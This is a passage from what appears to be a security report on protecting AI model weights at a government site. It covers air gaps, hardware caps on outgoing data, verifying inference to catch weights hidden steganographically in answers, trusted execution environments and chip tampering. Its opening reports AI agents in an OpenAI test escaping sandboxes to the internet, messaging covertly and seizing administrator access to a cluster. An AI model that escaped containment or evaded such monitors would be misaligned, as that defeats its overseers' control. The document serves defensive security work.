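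An air gap would almost certainly have kept OpenAI's agents away from Hugging Face. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they had an indirect physical path to the internet that only software blocked. Without that path, the flaws the agents found would not have let them reach the internet. An air gap also works when people misread a warning. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.

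But the air gap would have had to enclose the package service too. If OpenAI had cut every outside connection except that service's, the agents could have got out the same way. On an air-gapped network, the service could offer only packages that somebody had already brought in and checked. A good test of any claim of isolation is whether every system the contained machine can reach, directly or through other systems, also lacks an outside connection.

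A real air gap would also have prevented the three Anthropic incidents. The testers thought they had isolated the models, but they were wrong about a setting. It is easier to check that no cable is connected than to check a setting, although somebody still has to look for a forgotten modem or a second network card. The British case does not show whether isolation works, because the testers there had not tried to keep the model offline.

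An air gap would not have stopped what OpenAI's agents did inside the company. They exchanged messages through a service intended for downloads, and on 19 July they gained administrator access to a research cluster. The outer network in the SL5 design would have similar weak points, since it also lets models write and run experiments in confined environments. An agent that escaped from one of these would still have to get through the edge of the enclave. Signed code would make that harder, but the software at the edge could also have unknown flaws, so the design limits outgoing data in hardware as well.

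The conditions were also unusually bad. Besides the missing safeguards, the hacking test included 198 tasks, out of 898, that OpenAI's models had never solved. OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. In later experiments, agents with the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's commercial products were sometimes over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. A model that summarises reports for analysts would probably behave better than the July agents did. The designers of a secret network still cannot rely on that, because an attacker might have tampered with the model.

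OpenAI has since decided to run high-risk code in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network isolation. It bars this work from direct or indirect internet access, except through a service that supplies cached internet content for particular tasks. This is much stricter than before, but it is not an air gap, because security depends on how well the company built that service.

### What changes at a site for government users

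A site that only runs finished models for an agency needs less software in the enclave than a lab does, and changes it less often. The table compares the draft's rules with what such a site would probably need.

| Rule in the draft | At a site that only serves government users |
|---|---|
| No external connections | Keep on a dedicated network; an existing secret network may be unable to comply |
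| Each enclave in one facility, with no direct link to another | Keep; it costs little when nobody trains a model across sites |
| Only tested and signed code | Keep, and require signatures from both the lab and the agency |
| No interactive coding in the enclave | Keep; engineers would rarely need it, except for repairs |
| Two encryptors from different makers | Keep for links between sites, with NSA-certified devices where possible |
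| Hardened conduit even for encrypted traffic | Could relax to the ordinary SCIF rule where the government trusts the encryption |
| Encrypted drives for large transfers | Keep, mostly for bringing in new models |
| Shielded racks | Keep unless an outsider can get nowhere near the building |
| Confined environments for experiments that models run | Drop, unless users have agents that run code |
| Top vetting, and two people present, in every Red Zone | Keep in the server room; relax in the users' rooms |

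The last row matters because the draft requires every terminal to be in a Red Zone, where only people in the highest vetting tier, the custodians of the weights, may be without an escort. Two authorized people must also be present at all times. Read literally, these rules would require an analyst to have a weight custodian beside her whenever she asked the model a question. Government clearances could replace the lab's vetting, and users who can only send requests need not meet the same standard as people who can touch the servers.

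The first row is the hardest to satisfy. If any SIPRNet user could reach the model, every SIPRNet terminal would effectively become part of the SL5 network and need a room that meets SL5 requirements. SIPRNet also exchanges files with less secret networks through cross-domain solutions. Like OpenAI's package service, these devices are reachable from machines inside and connect to another network. They are designed for hostile traffic, unlike the package service, but they still provide a path out. An agency can build a small separate network with a limited number of terminals, or it can treat SIPRNet as hostile and rely on the enclave's own boundary. The second option would reach far more users, but it removes the air gap around the enclave, so the site would not follow the SL5 design.

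The draft leaves out some necessary rules because a lab that uses its own model has no separate customer. Requiring both the agency and the lab to sign the enclave's software would prevent the lab from adding a program that sends prompts back to the company, and the agency from adding one that copies the weights. The site would also have to separate users, so that an analyst in one compartment never receives text from another compartment through a shared log or temporary store.

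The agency would also have to screen incoming data differently from a lab. A lab can hold a suspicious dataset in the staging area until someone reviews it, but intelligence reports routinely quote adversaries, and an analyst may need a report within the hour. Some hostile text will therefore reach the model, so it is safer to limit what the model can do after reading it, for example by not letting it run commands.

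An agency may eventually have an official standard to follow instead. In the summer of 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes much of the US government's technical security guidance, released a first draft of SP 800-239, on the security of AI data centres. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) describes the draft as an analysis of threats and gaps, with basic recommendations, for sites that train or run models. The word "basic" suggests that the recommendations fall well short of SL5.

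### What the isolation costs

Isolation mainly slows down engineering. When a model misbehaves in the enclave, an engineer has to write a diagnostic program outside, test it, get it signed and send it in, then repeat the process for each follow-up question. She also has to work in a windowless room without a phone or video calls, and leave it to look things up online.

Nobody seems to have measured how much productivity is lost by working in a SCIF. Volkov and colleagues ask whether an auditor's productivity would fall by 20 per cent, by half or by a factor of ten, and leave the question to later work. They still regard SCIFs as a simple technology that gives a lot of security for little investment. That may be true of a reading room for a few auditors, but it is less plausible for a lab whose engineers all work inside a SCIF. A government site probably falls between the two, since its analysts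 already work under similar restrictions.

The design also reduces reliability. Its encryptors fail closed, meaning that a broken device stops traffic instead of letting it through unprotected. With two in series, a fault in either cuts the link, and Thiergart and colleagues have yet to work out how to provide spares. For a military headquarters with its model in another city, this alone might justify the expense of a local enclave.

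A lab also has to decide early. The task force wants labs to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of choosing to, which requires suitable buildings and chips to exist already. The group is aiming for 2028 or 2029. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the industry seems unlikely on its present course to reach SL5 before AI can automate AI research.

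Isolating the network could hinder training most. Labs may want to train one model across several data centres, which must exchange updates to the weights. For a trillion-parameter model, a full set of updates could be two terabytes. Sites that exchange a set every ten seconds do so 8,640 times a day, while couriers with encrypted drives might manage one exchange a day. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that such training may be infeasible under their rules. They offer one speculative alternative, a form of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which the sites synchronise once a day by drive, and they ask other researchers for better ideas.

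A government site that receives finished models avoids this problem. One delivery of drives every few months would be enough, and the enclaves at different bases would never need to exchange weights.

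## Limiting how much data can leave

Limiting outgoing data at the enclave's edge works because a model's weights are far larger than its answers. A page of English text takes up about 3 kilobytes, so a one-terabyte model equals about 330 million pages. If the connection out of the enclave is only just fast enough for the answers, an intruder who controls every machine inside still needs months or years to send the weights out.

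Thiergart and colleagues also ask for monitoring of outgoing traffic, but they rely on the cap if the monitoring misses the theft. The cap has to be in hardware because an intruder with administrator rights could change a software setting. It applies only to outgoing data, so documents and new models can still come in at full speed. It also has to cover every outgoing connection, including those for logs, backups and maintenance, or the intruder will use an uncapped one.

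The same principle could help police a treaty. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest giving a group of, say, 128 chips fast connections to one another and a very slow one to the outside. The chips could still run a model that answers questions in text, but they could not usefully join a large training run elsewhere.

### How low the cap has to be

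The shortest time in which a thief could send out the weights is

time = weight size ÷ (compression ratio × outbound rate)

The compression ratio is the file's original size divided by its compressed size, so it is 1 if the thief does not compress the file. The formula assumes the thief can use the whole connection for stolen data. A thief who has to leave room for genuine answers would need longer.

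At one megabyte per second, sending out a terabyte of uncompressed weights takes a million seconds, or 11.6 days. Stretching the theft to a year requires a cap of about 32 kilobytes per second. Models write in tokens, fragments of text that average roughly four bytes in English, so this cap allows about 8,000 tokens per second. If the thief could compress the weights 16-fold, the cap would have to fall to about 2 kilobytes, or 500 tokens, per second. That is enough for ten simultaneous users at 50 tokens per second each, which is faster than most people read.

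Thiergart and colleagues leave each organisation to choose a cap according to the size of its model and the attackers it expects. A cap low enough that stealing the full weights would take a year is a reasonable target, given how quickly models age. A site that replaces its model every six months and deletes the old one might accept a cap twice as high. But successive versions of a model can share most of their weights, in which case pieces of one would help a thief complete another.

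A low cap also gives defenders more time to notice a theft. If they have a 0.1 per cent chance of discovering it on any given day, they have about a 31 per cent chance of discovering it within a year. At 1 per cent a day, the chance rises to 97 per cent.

### How far a thief could compress the weights

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) makes a claim close to the 16-fold figure. It claims that a thief, who can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with further training, could compress a model by a factor of 16 to 100 "with minimal trade-offs". A company that compresses a model for its own use usually stops at about a quarter of the original size, because it needs the model to run well immediately.

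The evidence for a compression ratio of 16 is fairly good, but it comes from one small model with 1.5 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues compressed it from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, a ratio of about 14. After repair, it scored 54.9 per cent on a standard multiple-choice exam, compared with 56.5 per cent for the original. A model with 7 billion parameters did much worse at about 1.5 bits per weight. Its score fell from 70.5 to 48.5 per cent on a test where guessing gives about 25 per cent, although its repair used only a twentieth as much training text.

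The highest compression ratios are much less certain. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the researchers found little error between the compressed weights and the originals at 0.1 bits per weight, but they did not fully test what the model could still do. They also saw signs that larger models compress more easily, which would make frontier models easier to steal, but nobody has shown this for a model of that size.

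These ratios are measured from two bytes per weight. The terabyte in the worked example is a trillion weights at one byte each, so compressing them to the same number of bits gives only half the ratio. The best-supported result, 1.15 bits per weight, becomes a ratio of 7. A ratio of 16 would require half a bit per weight. At 0.58 bits, the nearest level tested, the small model's score dropped to 48.4 per cent.

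| Ratio, from one byte per weight | Evidence | Cap for a one-year theft | People served at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No compression | 32 kB/s | 160 |
| 7 | Small model kept nearly all its score | 4.5 kB/s | 23 |
| 16 | Small model lost about 8 points at a slightly lower ratio | 2 kB/s | 10 |
| 80 | Weights matched closely; no full tests | 0.4 kB/s | 2 |

Seven is therefore the better estimate of what a thief could do today. But a site will use its hardware for years while compression improves, so 16 is a sensible figure to design for. The calculations below use 16 unless otherwise noted.

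Brown and colleagues also tested three defences. Retraining a model to make its weights harder to compress raised the thief's cost by only 3 to 10 per cent. Another defence was to rearrange the weights at intervals so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together. The researchers found an easy way to undo this for a single layer, but recovering the whole model that way was much harder.

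They preferred to hide a mark in the weights that records where and when a copy was made. Adding the mark to one layer took a tenth of a second, and it survived further training, though they did not test it against deliberate attempts to remove it. The mark cannot prevent theft, but on a government network it could settle a dispute between the lab and the agency over whose copy had leaked.

### Spending the allowance

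Many models write long reasoning before they answer. If 90% of the output tokens are reasoning, removing the reasoning at the edge lets the same connection serve ten times as many people. Any program that checks the reasoning for signs of misuse would then have to run inside.

Thiergart and colleagues also suggest combining results before they leave. An analyst who wants to know how many of 10,000 intercepted messages mention a certain port needs a count and perhaps a list, not 10,000 answers. Ordinary compression would shrink the outgoing text further. Brown and colleagues credit that idea to a 2024 proposal by Greenblatt, who also argued for upload limits in general.

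Operators can move systems that exchange a lot of data with the model into the enclave, so that this traffic never crosses the edge. However, every program added to the enclave may contain a flaw that an intruder can use. The move makes sense for a classifier that reads every token the model writes, but much less sense for a document library, because the documents travel towards the model and do not count against the outgoing limit.

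### Checking that the model really wrote the answers

An intruder who has taken over the server can hide stolen data in ordinary answers, a technique called steganography. For example, where "big" and "large" would both fit, one word could stand for 0 and the other for 1. The answer reads normally, but an accomplice who receives it can recover the hidden bits.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes to detect weights smuggled out in a model's answers by running a sample of the answers again. A model draws each token at random from the likely ones, but a computer generates this randomness from a starting number called the seed. The same weights, prompt and seed should therefore produce the same answer. A gateway records all prompts, answers and seeds, and a separate trusted server checks a random selection. Checking an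 answer takes several times less computation than generating it, because the server can process the finished answer all at once instead of token by token.

The comparison is never exact. Chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how busy they are, so even a server that hasn't been tampered with sometimes picks a different token when two are nearly tied. In the researchers' experiments, this affected about 2 per cent of tokens. A thief who wants to avoid detection can hide data only in these near-ties. Where the checker would accept either of two tokens, the thief can send at most one bit. Adding up the bits across all such points gives an upper limit on the leak, whatever method the thief uses.

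Rinberg and colleagues calculate that, for a model with 30 billion parameters, less than 0.5 per cent of the outgoing traffic could carry stolen data. In their example, stealing a one-terabyte model from a busy service would take more than 200 days instead of about one day. They give the false-alarm rate as below 1 per cent in one place and 0.01 per cent in another, which makes the result harder to judge.

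Rinberg and colleagues classified individual tokens but left open how to combine the evidence from many of them. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested their classification with an added rule that raised the alarm at the first "dangerous" token. The rule raised false alarms on 98 to 100 per cent of honest streams of 250 answers and completely missed the simpler of the paper's two attacks.

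Their replacement works like a gambler who bets that the server is dishonest. The gambler starts with a stake of 1, and after each answer the monitor multiplies the stake by

1 + λ(A − q)

Here A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 otherwise, q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ is the size of the bet. The alarm goes off if the stake reaches 200. If the server is honest, the gambler cannot expect to gain, and the chance that this ever happens is at most 1 in 200. The monitor averages seven such bets, each with a different threshold for what counts as suspicious. The chance of any false alarm, allowing for a bad estimate of q, stays below 1 per cent however long the monitoring lasts.

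In tests on four models, the monitor raised no false alarms. It always caught an attacker who did not know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers. An attacker who knew the seed could restrict the hidden data to near-ties and was much harder to catch. On one model, the monitor did not detect a leak of 0.03 bits per token within 250 answers.

That leak is far too slow for stealing weights. At 8,000 tokens a second, it amounts to about 30 bytes a second, so even a model compressed 16-fold would take more than 60 years to steal. But a 32-byte encryption key could leak in about 8,400 tokens, or 17 answers of ordinary length.

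The guarantee also depends on legitimate traffic staying similar to what it was when the monitor was set up. Analysts' questions may change abruptly in a crisis, when a false alarm would do the most harm, so the site would need to recalibrate the monitor for different kinds of work.

On a secret network, the checking server would itself need strong protection. It holds another copy of the weights, along with prompts and answers that may be secret, and the scheme fails if the intruder controls it too. Rinberg and colleagues also assume that nobody can alter the records, predict which answers the server will check, or send data out by another route such as the timing of messages, and they accept that the method is not enough by itself.

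It is safer to keep the cap low and use the checks to find an intruder sooner than to rely on them to justify a looser cap. If the checks hold the leak to 0.5 per cent, a cap of 400 kilobytes per second would protect the weights as well as a cap of 2 kilobytes per second does without them. But an intruder who defeated the checks could take the compressed model in under two days at the higher cap. The checks can also reveal an altered model, which a cap cannot do.

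### From forty analysts to a million users

A strict cap on outgoing data can easily accommodate a few dozen analysts. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes. Forty analysts who each receive ten times as much would use 12 megabytes a day, while a cap of 2 kilobytes per second allows about 170 megabytes. If all forty asked at once, they might have to wait, because sending forty answers at full speed would take four times the permitted rate. Hardware that limited the daily total instead of the rate per second would remove most of this delay without letting a thief take more data over the year.

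The principle no longer works with a million users, about the scale of the Pentagon's own AI platform. If each user receives ten pages a day, the total is 30 gigabytes a day. A connection with that capacity could also carry out the whole terabyte of weights in 33 days, or in under five days with the 7-fold compression already demonstrated.

Dividing users among many enclaves, each with its own low cap, helps less than it seems to, because an intruder in 100 enclaves could take a different hundredth of the weights from each. If the enclaves all run the same software, one flaw might let an intruder into all of them. A more promising approach is to reserve the strongest model for the few thousand people who need it and give everyone else a model whose theft would matter less, such as one with public weights.

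### Agents, pictures and small files

An agent may work for hours and write far more than a person would ever read. Ten agents running continuously at 50 tokens a second each would use up a cap of 2 kilobytes per second. Most of their output consists of reasoning and instructions to other programs, so less data would leave if those programs ran inside the enclave and only the final report came out. This works for fixed tools such as a calculator, but the enclave's rules forbid agents from writing and running their own code. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the strong model could instead write a plan for a less capable model outside to carry out, which saves bandwidth but may give worse results.

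Images and video are even harder to fit within a limit on outgoing data. Brown and colleagues estimate that one generated image takes up 1.5 megabytes, as much as 50 days of an average user's text, and would take more than 12 minutes to leave at 2 kilobytes per second. A single video stream needs about 625 kilobytes per second, a rate at which the compressed weights could leave in little more than a day. The site can avoid this problem by sending a written description out of the enclave and having a separate model generate the image, provided that the second model's weights need less protection. Satellite photographs that an analyst sends in for the model to examine don't raise this problem, because they enter the enclave rather than leave it.

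The cap also does little to protect anything small, so it protects the lab's large models far better than the government's secrets. A model with 8 billion parameters at one byte each could leave in three days at 32 kilobytes per second, even uncompressed. Thiergart and colleagues therefore require other controls wherever the model is not much larger than the output its users need. An agency that trains a large model on its own reports may store the changes as a separate file of a few hundred megabytes, which could leave within hours, and the reports themselves could leave in seconds.

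The limit also does not stop someone from collecting the model's answers and training an imitation on them. At 2 kilobytes per second, a year's output is about 16 billion tokens, a lot of training text. Brown and colleagues note that such imitations usually perform much worse than the original, so this is a lesser threat than theft of the weights.

A cap on network traffic doesn't stop someone from carrying the data out on a drive. A portable drive that writes a gigabyte per second could copy the terabyte in under 20 minutes, and Brown and colleagues explicitly exclude this kind of theft from their calculations. The site has to block ports, search people, destroy failed drives instead of returning them to the manufacturer, and keep track of the encrypted drives it uses for large transfers.

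### What labs have adopted

The clearest public example is Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which describes the security measures introduced with its Claude Opus 4 model. These included "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic called the controls experimental and did not say what the limit was. One early benefit was that its engineers had to find out how data was leaving those systems, which made unusual traffic easier to spot.

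Anthropic aimed for less than the SL5 draft does. It hoped eventually to set the limits low enough that a thief would have great difficulty removing the weights before being detected, whereas the SL5 cap has to work even if the thief is never detected. The measures were not meant to stop state attackers who targeted the company specifically. Anthropic also expected that it might one day have to move its weights to air-gapped networks, and saw the limits as a step towards that.

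A commercial lab cannot easily lower its cap on outgoing data much further while it serves the public from the same machines. According to Rinberg and colleagues, inference providers' traffic is often hundreds of gigabytes per day. At 300 gigabytes a day, a terabyte could leave in less than four days. A secret network with a few dozen users could set a far lower cap than the lab that supplies its model.

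It is unclear how far Anthropic has tightened its limits since May 2025. It later admitted that its protections were not sufficient against state hackers, which suggests that the limits are not yet a hard cap. One of its employees, Keri Warr, co-wrote both papers on checking outputs, and Rinberg et al. thank a colleague for lessons from using their scheme "in real-world settings", without naming the company. It is also unclear whether OpenAI or Google limits outgoing data in a comparable way.

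## Keeping weights and prompts encrypted while the model runs

A cap on outgoing data slows theft, but anyone who can read the memory of the enclave's machines can still see the weights and the prompts. Whichever side runs the machines, the lab or the agency, can therefore read what the other wants to keep secret.

With ordinary encryption, a processor has to decrypt the weights and prompts before it can compute with them. Methods exist for computing directly on encrypted data, but they are far too slow for a large model. The practical approach is confidential computing, which decrypts the data only inside a protected area of a processor called a trusted execution environment (TEE). The TEE is designed so that neither the rest of the machine nor its operator can read what is inside. The weights are encrypted everywhere except inside the chip that is working on them, though people often describe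 this as keeping them encrypted while the model runs.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) protects a program from the machine it runs on. Disk encryption doesn't do this, because the weights become readable as soon as the server loads them. Neither does a sandbox, which protects the machine from the program. A hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and performs operations with them, comes closer. According to IT Brew's *NSA rolls out security guidance for companies using AI systems* (2024), the NSA advised organisations to encrypt weights, outputs and logs and to keep the keys in such a module. But if an ordinary server then runs the decrypted model, the server's administrator can copy the weights from memory.

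### From switching on to an encrypted answer

An AI server contains accelerators, the chips that do the model's arithmetic, and a host, an ordinary computer that feeds them data. Administrators control the host, as does any hacker who breaks into it. The design by Thiergart and colleagues therefore treats the host as hostile and puts the protection in the accelerators.

At the factory, the manufacturer embeds a secret key in each accelerator as its identity. When the server starts, the accelerator performs a check called secure boot to confirm that the manufacturer signed its firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip. It rejects any other firmware, even if an attacker fully controls the host. The chip also computes a hash, called a measurement, of each piece of software it loads.

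The accelerator then requests the key to the weights from the lab's key server, which replies with a random number. The accelerator returns an attestation, which contains the number and the accelerator's measurements and is signed with a key that the host cannot read. The server checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip, that the measurements match software the lab has approved, and that the random number is the one it just sent. Without the last check, an intruder could alter the software and replay an attestation from before the change.

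If everything matches, the server encrypts the weights' decryption key so that only that accelerator can recover it. The encrypted weights can already be on the site's disks, so the server only has to send the 32-byte key.

The host passes the encrypted weights to the accelerator, which cuts off the host's access to the relevant memory before decrypting the weights. A large model needs several accelerators, which check one another's identities without relying on the host and encrypt the traffic between them.

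The agency can protect its prompts in the same way. An analyst's terminal requests an attestation, compares its measurements with those of software the agency has approved, and encrypts the prompt for the accelerator. The accelerator encrypts the answer before the host can access it. An administrator watching the host sees only encrypted data, though she can tell roughly how long the messages are and when they pass through the host.

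An attestation identifies the software but is not evidence that it is safe. If the approved program has a feature that saves prompts for the lab, the attestation will still be valid. The agency needs someone to read the source code, rebuild the program from it, and check that its measurement matches the one in the attestation. The lab may object, because its inference software is also a trade secret. A cleared examiner whom both sides trust could do the work.

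Encryption all the way to the user also interferes with checks at the enclave's edge. The gateway that Rinberg and colleagues proposed has to read each answer to run it again, and a filter for hostile documents has to read the prompts. The site can run these checks inside protected environments and give them the keys, but then both sides have more software to trust. If the site instead encrypts only as far as the edge, the gateway's administrators can read every prompt and answer.

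### Releasing the key at an air-gapped site

Nothing on an air-gapped network can reach a key server at the lab or the accelerator manufacturer's online services, which normally supply certificates, lists of withdrawn keys and the expected measurements for the accelerator's firmware. A lab that runs its own model can put a key server on the same network, but on a government network that server would be in the customer's building.

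The simplest solution is for the lab to deliver a sealed hardware security module to act as the lab's key server. The module holds the key to the weights and the list of approved measurements, and it checks attestations as a server at the lab would. Couriers bring in updated lists on drives. The lab has to trust the seal because the agency always has possession of the module.

The lab could instead avoid using a key server by recording the identity of every accelerator at the site before delivery and encrypting the weights' key separately for each one. Each chip can decrypt its copy of the key only if it is running approved software. Intruders then have no central store of keys to attack, but the site can't run the model on a replacement chip until the lab supplies a new key.

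Either arrangement can require both sides' consent. Thiergart and colleagues want two authorized people for sensitive operations on the weights, and suggest enforcing this by splitting the key. Suppose the key is K, a string of 256 bits. The lab picks a random string A of the same length and computes

B = K ⊕ A

where ⊕ means flipping each bit of K wherever A has a 1. The lab keeps A and the agency gets B. Combining the two gives K again, but either one alone looks like random noise and reveals nothing about the key. The drawback is that after a power cut at three in the morning, the model stays down until both keyholders arrive.

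The lab also cannot react quickly without a connection. An online key server can refuse the next request as soon as the lab suspects something, but a site with its own key server will keep releasing keys until somebody visits, unless the keys expire. A 90-day limit would be a reasonable compromise, but the module would need its own protected clock, because an administrator could otherwise set the time back. The agency would also have to accept that a late courier could shut down the model.

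For a single site, the sealed module with a split key seems the best of these options. It still checks each attestation, and replacing a chip requires only updating the module's list. An agency that needs the model to restart without outside help will probably reject the split key.

### What current chips leave unprotected

Commercial accelerators already provide some of these features, but Thiergart and colleagues find gaps. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code verification depend on a TEE in the host's main processor (CPU). An attacker who breaks the CPU's protection may therefore be able to reach the model on the accelerator. A lab that relies on Blackwell has to trust the CPU's manufacturer as well as Nvidia.

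Manufacturers also exclude physical attacks from the threats their products are meant to resist. This is reasonable for a business that rents servers from a large cloud company and mainly worries about hackers, but much less so for a lab that wants protection from the organisation that owns the building where the servers are kept.

In October 2025 a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix showed that this gap can be exploited with a device that costs less than $1,000 to build. The device fits between a server's processor and its memory and records the traffic. Current Intel and AMD server processors encrypt this traffic, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result, so patterns remain visible. The team used these patterns to recover secret keys, including some that Intel processors use to sign attestations. An attacker with those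 signing keys could make an unprotected AI workload on Nvidia chips appear protected. Another group, led from KU Leuven, used about $50 of parts to defeat TEEs on servers with an older type of memory.

A forged attestation undermines every later step, because the key server sees a valid signature and releases the decryption key to a machine without the required protections. The forger may not need to attack a machine at the site, since a signing key taken from any genuine processor could produce a convincing signature. The lab should therefore accept attestations only from specific chips that it has recorded in advance. This is easier for one closed site than for a public cloud where the machines keep changing.

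Both attacks require opening the server, so neither works over a network. A foreign spy would have to get into a guarded server room and do so in front of a second person. An agency that had decided to copy its supplier's model would not face these obstacles. Today's TEEs therefore give a lab useful protection against hackers and against an administrator working remotely, but little against a customer willing to open the server.

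Thiergart and colleagues describe a further weakness, the composition attack, in which a compromised host misuses operations that are each legitimate. For example, one approved operation might copy a block of memory and another might return a block to the user. Together they are meant to deliver an answer, but the host could change their order or the blocks they act on so that they deliver part of the weights. Signing each operation does not prevent this.

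Speed is a smaller problem. In 2024, engineers at Phala, a company that sells confidential computing, measured the slowdown on Nvidia's earlier H100 chip. It was below 7 per cent for most typical requests and close to zero for larger models and longer texts. Most of the slowdown came from moving encrypted data between the CPU and the accelerator, and a larger model does more computation for each byte it moves. To make up for a 7 per cent loss, a site would need about eight extra chips for every hundred. However, the largest model tested had 70 billion parameters and, in compressed form, fit on one chip. The results do not show how much speed a model spread over many chips would lose by encrypting the links between them.

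### Excluding the CPU, or sealing the whole machine

Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for Huawei's Ascend accelerators, removes the CPU from the components that users have to trust. The accelerator itself controls which parts of its memory the host can reach, and its firmware defends against composition attacks by checking that operations run in an approved sequence. Thiergart and colleagues consider the approach promising. An American agency could hardly buy chips from Huawei, a Chinese company, so it would need another manufacturer to adopt the idea. That takes years, because the features have to be in the chip's design before it goes to the factory.

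A lab can defend against composition attacks without the manufacturer's help. The programs that run on an accelerator are called kernels, and a model normally uses a long series of them. The lab could merge many small kernels into a few large ones and verify that these cannot output the weights, alone or in combination. A compromised host would then have fewer kernels to rearrange. This defense makes the inference software harder to write, and it does not help against somebody who opens the machine.

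Protection from physical attack calls for different hardware. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields. They ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among ways to improve AI security, and a "tamper-proof secure weight module" eighth. The module would be specialised, tamper-resistant hardware that protects weights against theft or misuse. It resembles the sealed device that RAND expects customers to use at SL5. The ranking suggests demand for such a module, but it isn't evidence that anyone can build one large enough for a frontier model.

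Erasing keys when somebody tampers with the hardware already works on a small scale in some hardware security modules, which use sensors around their circuits to detect intrusions such as drilling through the casing. The same method would suit encrypted weights, because erasing a 32-byte key makes a terabyte of weights on disk useless. The device would also have to cut power to the accelerators at once, since their memory holds the weights unencrypted.

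Size is the main difficulty. A rack of AI servers can use more than 100 kilowatts, so power cables and cooling pipes would have to pass through the seal. Repairs are another problem, because technicians could not open the sealed cabinet without destroying the keys. If 5 per cent of chips fail each year, a cabinet with 72 of them would lose three or four annually. The manufacturer could include spare chips, or the lab could replace the whole cabinet from time to time.

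No device is likely to be tamper-proof. A tamper-evident seal shows afterwards that somebody opened the device, which could help the lab in a lawsuit but would not get the weights back. A tamper-responding device erases its keys when it detects an attempt to open it, so an attacker has to defeat the sensors first, which a state might manage if it had several identical devices to practise on.

| Measure | Status |
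|---|---|
| Hardware security modules for keys | On sale |
| AI chips with protected memory and attestation | On sale; Blackwell depends on the CPU |
| Accelerator that excludes the CPU and checks the order of operations | Research design (Ascend-CC) |
| Merged kernels that provably cannot output the weights | Proposed |
| Tamper protection for an accelerator's cores and memory | Required by the SL5 draft; outside commercial threat models |
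| Secure weight module for a frontier model | Proposed |

### Chips altered before delivery

All of these protections depend on the chip matching its manufacturer's design. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who alters the chip during manufacturing can add a hidden circuit that bypasses all the other protections. Attestation detects a counterfeit chip that lacks a genuine identity key, but not a genuine chip with an extra circuit, because the identity key still works and the firmware's measurements are still correct.

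The manufacturer's signing key is another target. Accelerators accept any firmware with a valid signature, and the firmware controls memory isolation, attestation and encryption. Anyone who steals the key, or persuades an employee to misuse it, can switch off all three. A government with legal power over the manufacturer might also demand that it sign altered firmware, which matters to a lab that wants protection from that government. If the lab approves only specific firmware measurements, its key server will withhold keys from a chip running the altered firmware, provided that the chip still reports its measurements accurately.

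The draft requires tests on a sample of the accelerators before a site accepts a delivery. Testers try to read protected memory from the host, check that attestations are valid, and confirm that the chips reject unsigned firmware. Inspectors also examine critical hardware with X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests before first use and periodically afterwards.

Sampling is much better at finding widespread tampering than a few targeted changes. If a saboteur has altered one chip in ten, testing 50 chips will miss all the altered ones only about 0.5 per cent of the time, assuming the test recognises an altered chip. If he has altered only one chip in a batch of 1,000, testing 50 will miss it 95 per cent of the time. The site can reduce the risk of targeted tampering by choosing chips at random from the manufacturer's ordinary stock, so that a saboteur cannot know which ones will end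 up in the enclave. This conflicts with another precaution, using customised parts, which makes substitutions easier to detect.

Under the draft, buyers would also keep an inventory of suppliers, extend security requirements to subcontractors, and use several suppliers where possible. Using several suppliers is difficult for AI accelerators because few companies make suitable ones. Government sites have an advantage over labs in their access to the Trusted Foundry programme, a government scheme for vetted chip production. Thiergart and colleagues note that private companies can use it only when working on a government contract. But they suggest it only for some components, and it is unlikely to produce the accelerators themselves.

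After delivery, the lab and the agency each have reason to suspect the other of tampering with the machines. The agency could swap a component for one that copies the weights, and the lab could have arranged for one that records prompts. If representatives of both jointly inspect and seal the machines on arrival, neither side can easily alter them without the other noticing.

### The December 2026 warning on encryption

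On 2 December 2026, the NSA warned of a "significant threat" to encryption and urged owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is intended to withstand both quantum and ordinary computers. National security systems include any that hold classified defence information (MeriTalk, *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*). Frontier AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptographic systems now in use, according to gHale's *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026). Otto reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) that the NSA attributed the threat to the combination of these discoveries and quantum computing.

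The agency did not identify the discoveries. The most likely candidate is a result Anthropic published two days earlier. Its unreleased Claude models had found a new way for a quantum computer to attack the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the US government's post-quantum standards. Asianet Newsable's *NSA Accelerates Move to Post Quantum Encryption for Critical Systems* reports that the method is much slower than existing techniques at the key sizes people use. Otto reports that Anthropic said it was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run. NIST (2026) examined the result and said it remained confident in its standards.

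The NSA still recommends both methods, which are on CNSA 2.0, its approved list for national security systems. Stern (2026) presents the list by purpose, and the table applies it to an enclave that uses confidential inference.

| Part of the design | What an attacker could do by breaking today's method | Replacement in CNSA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures on firmware | Load firmware that switches off the protections | LMS or XMSS |
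| Signatures on attestations | Impersonate an approved chip and obtain the weights' key | ML-DSA-87 |
| Key exchange, for prompts and for the weights' key | Decrypt messages, including ones recorded earlier | ML-KEM-1024 |
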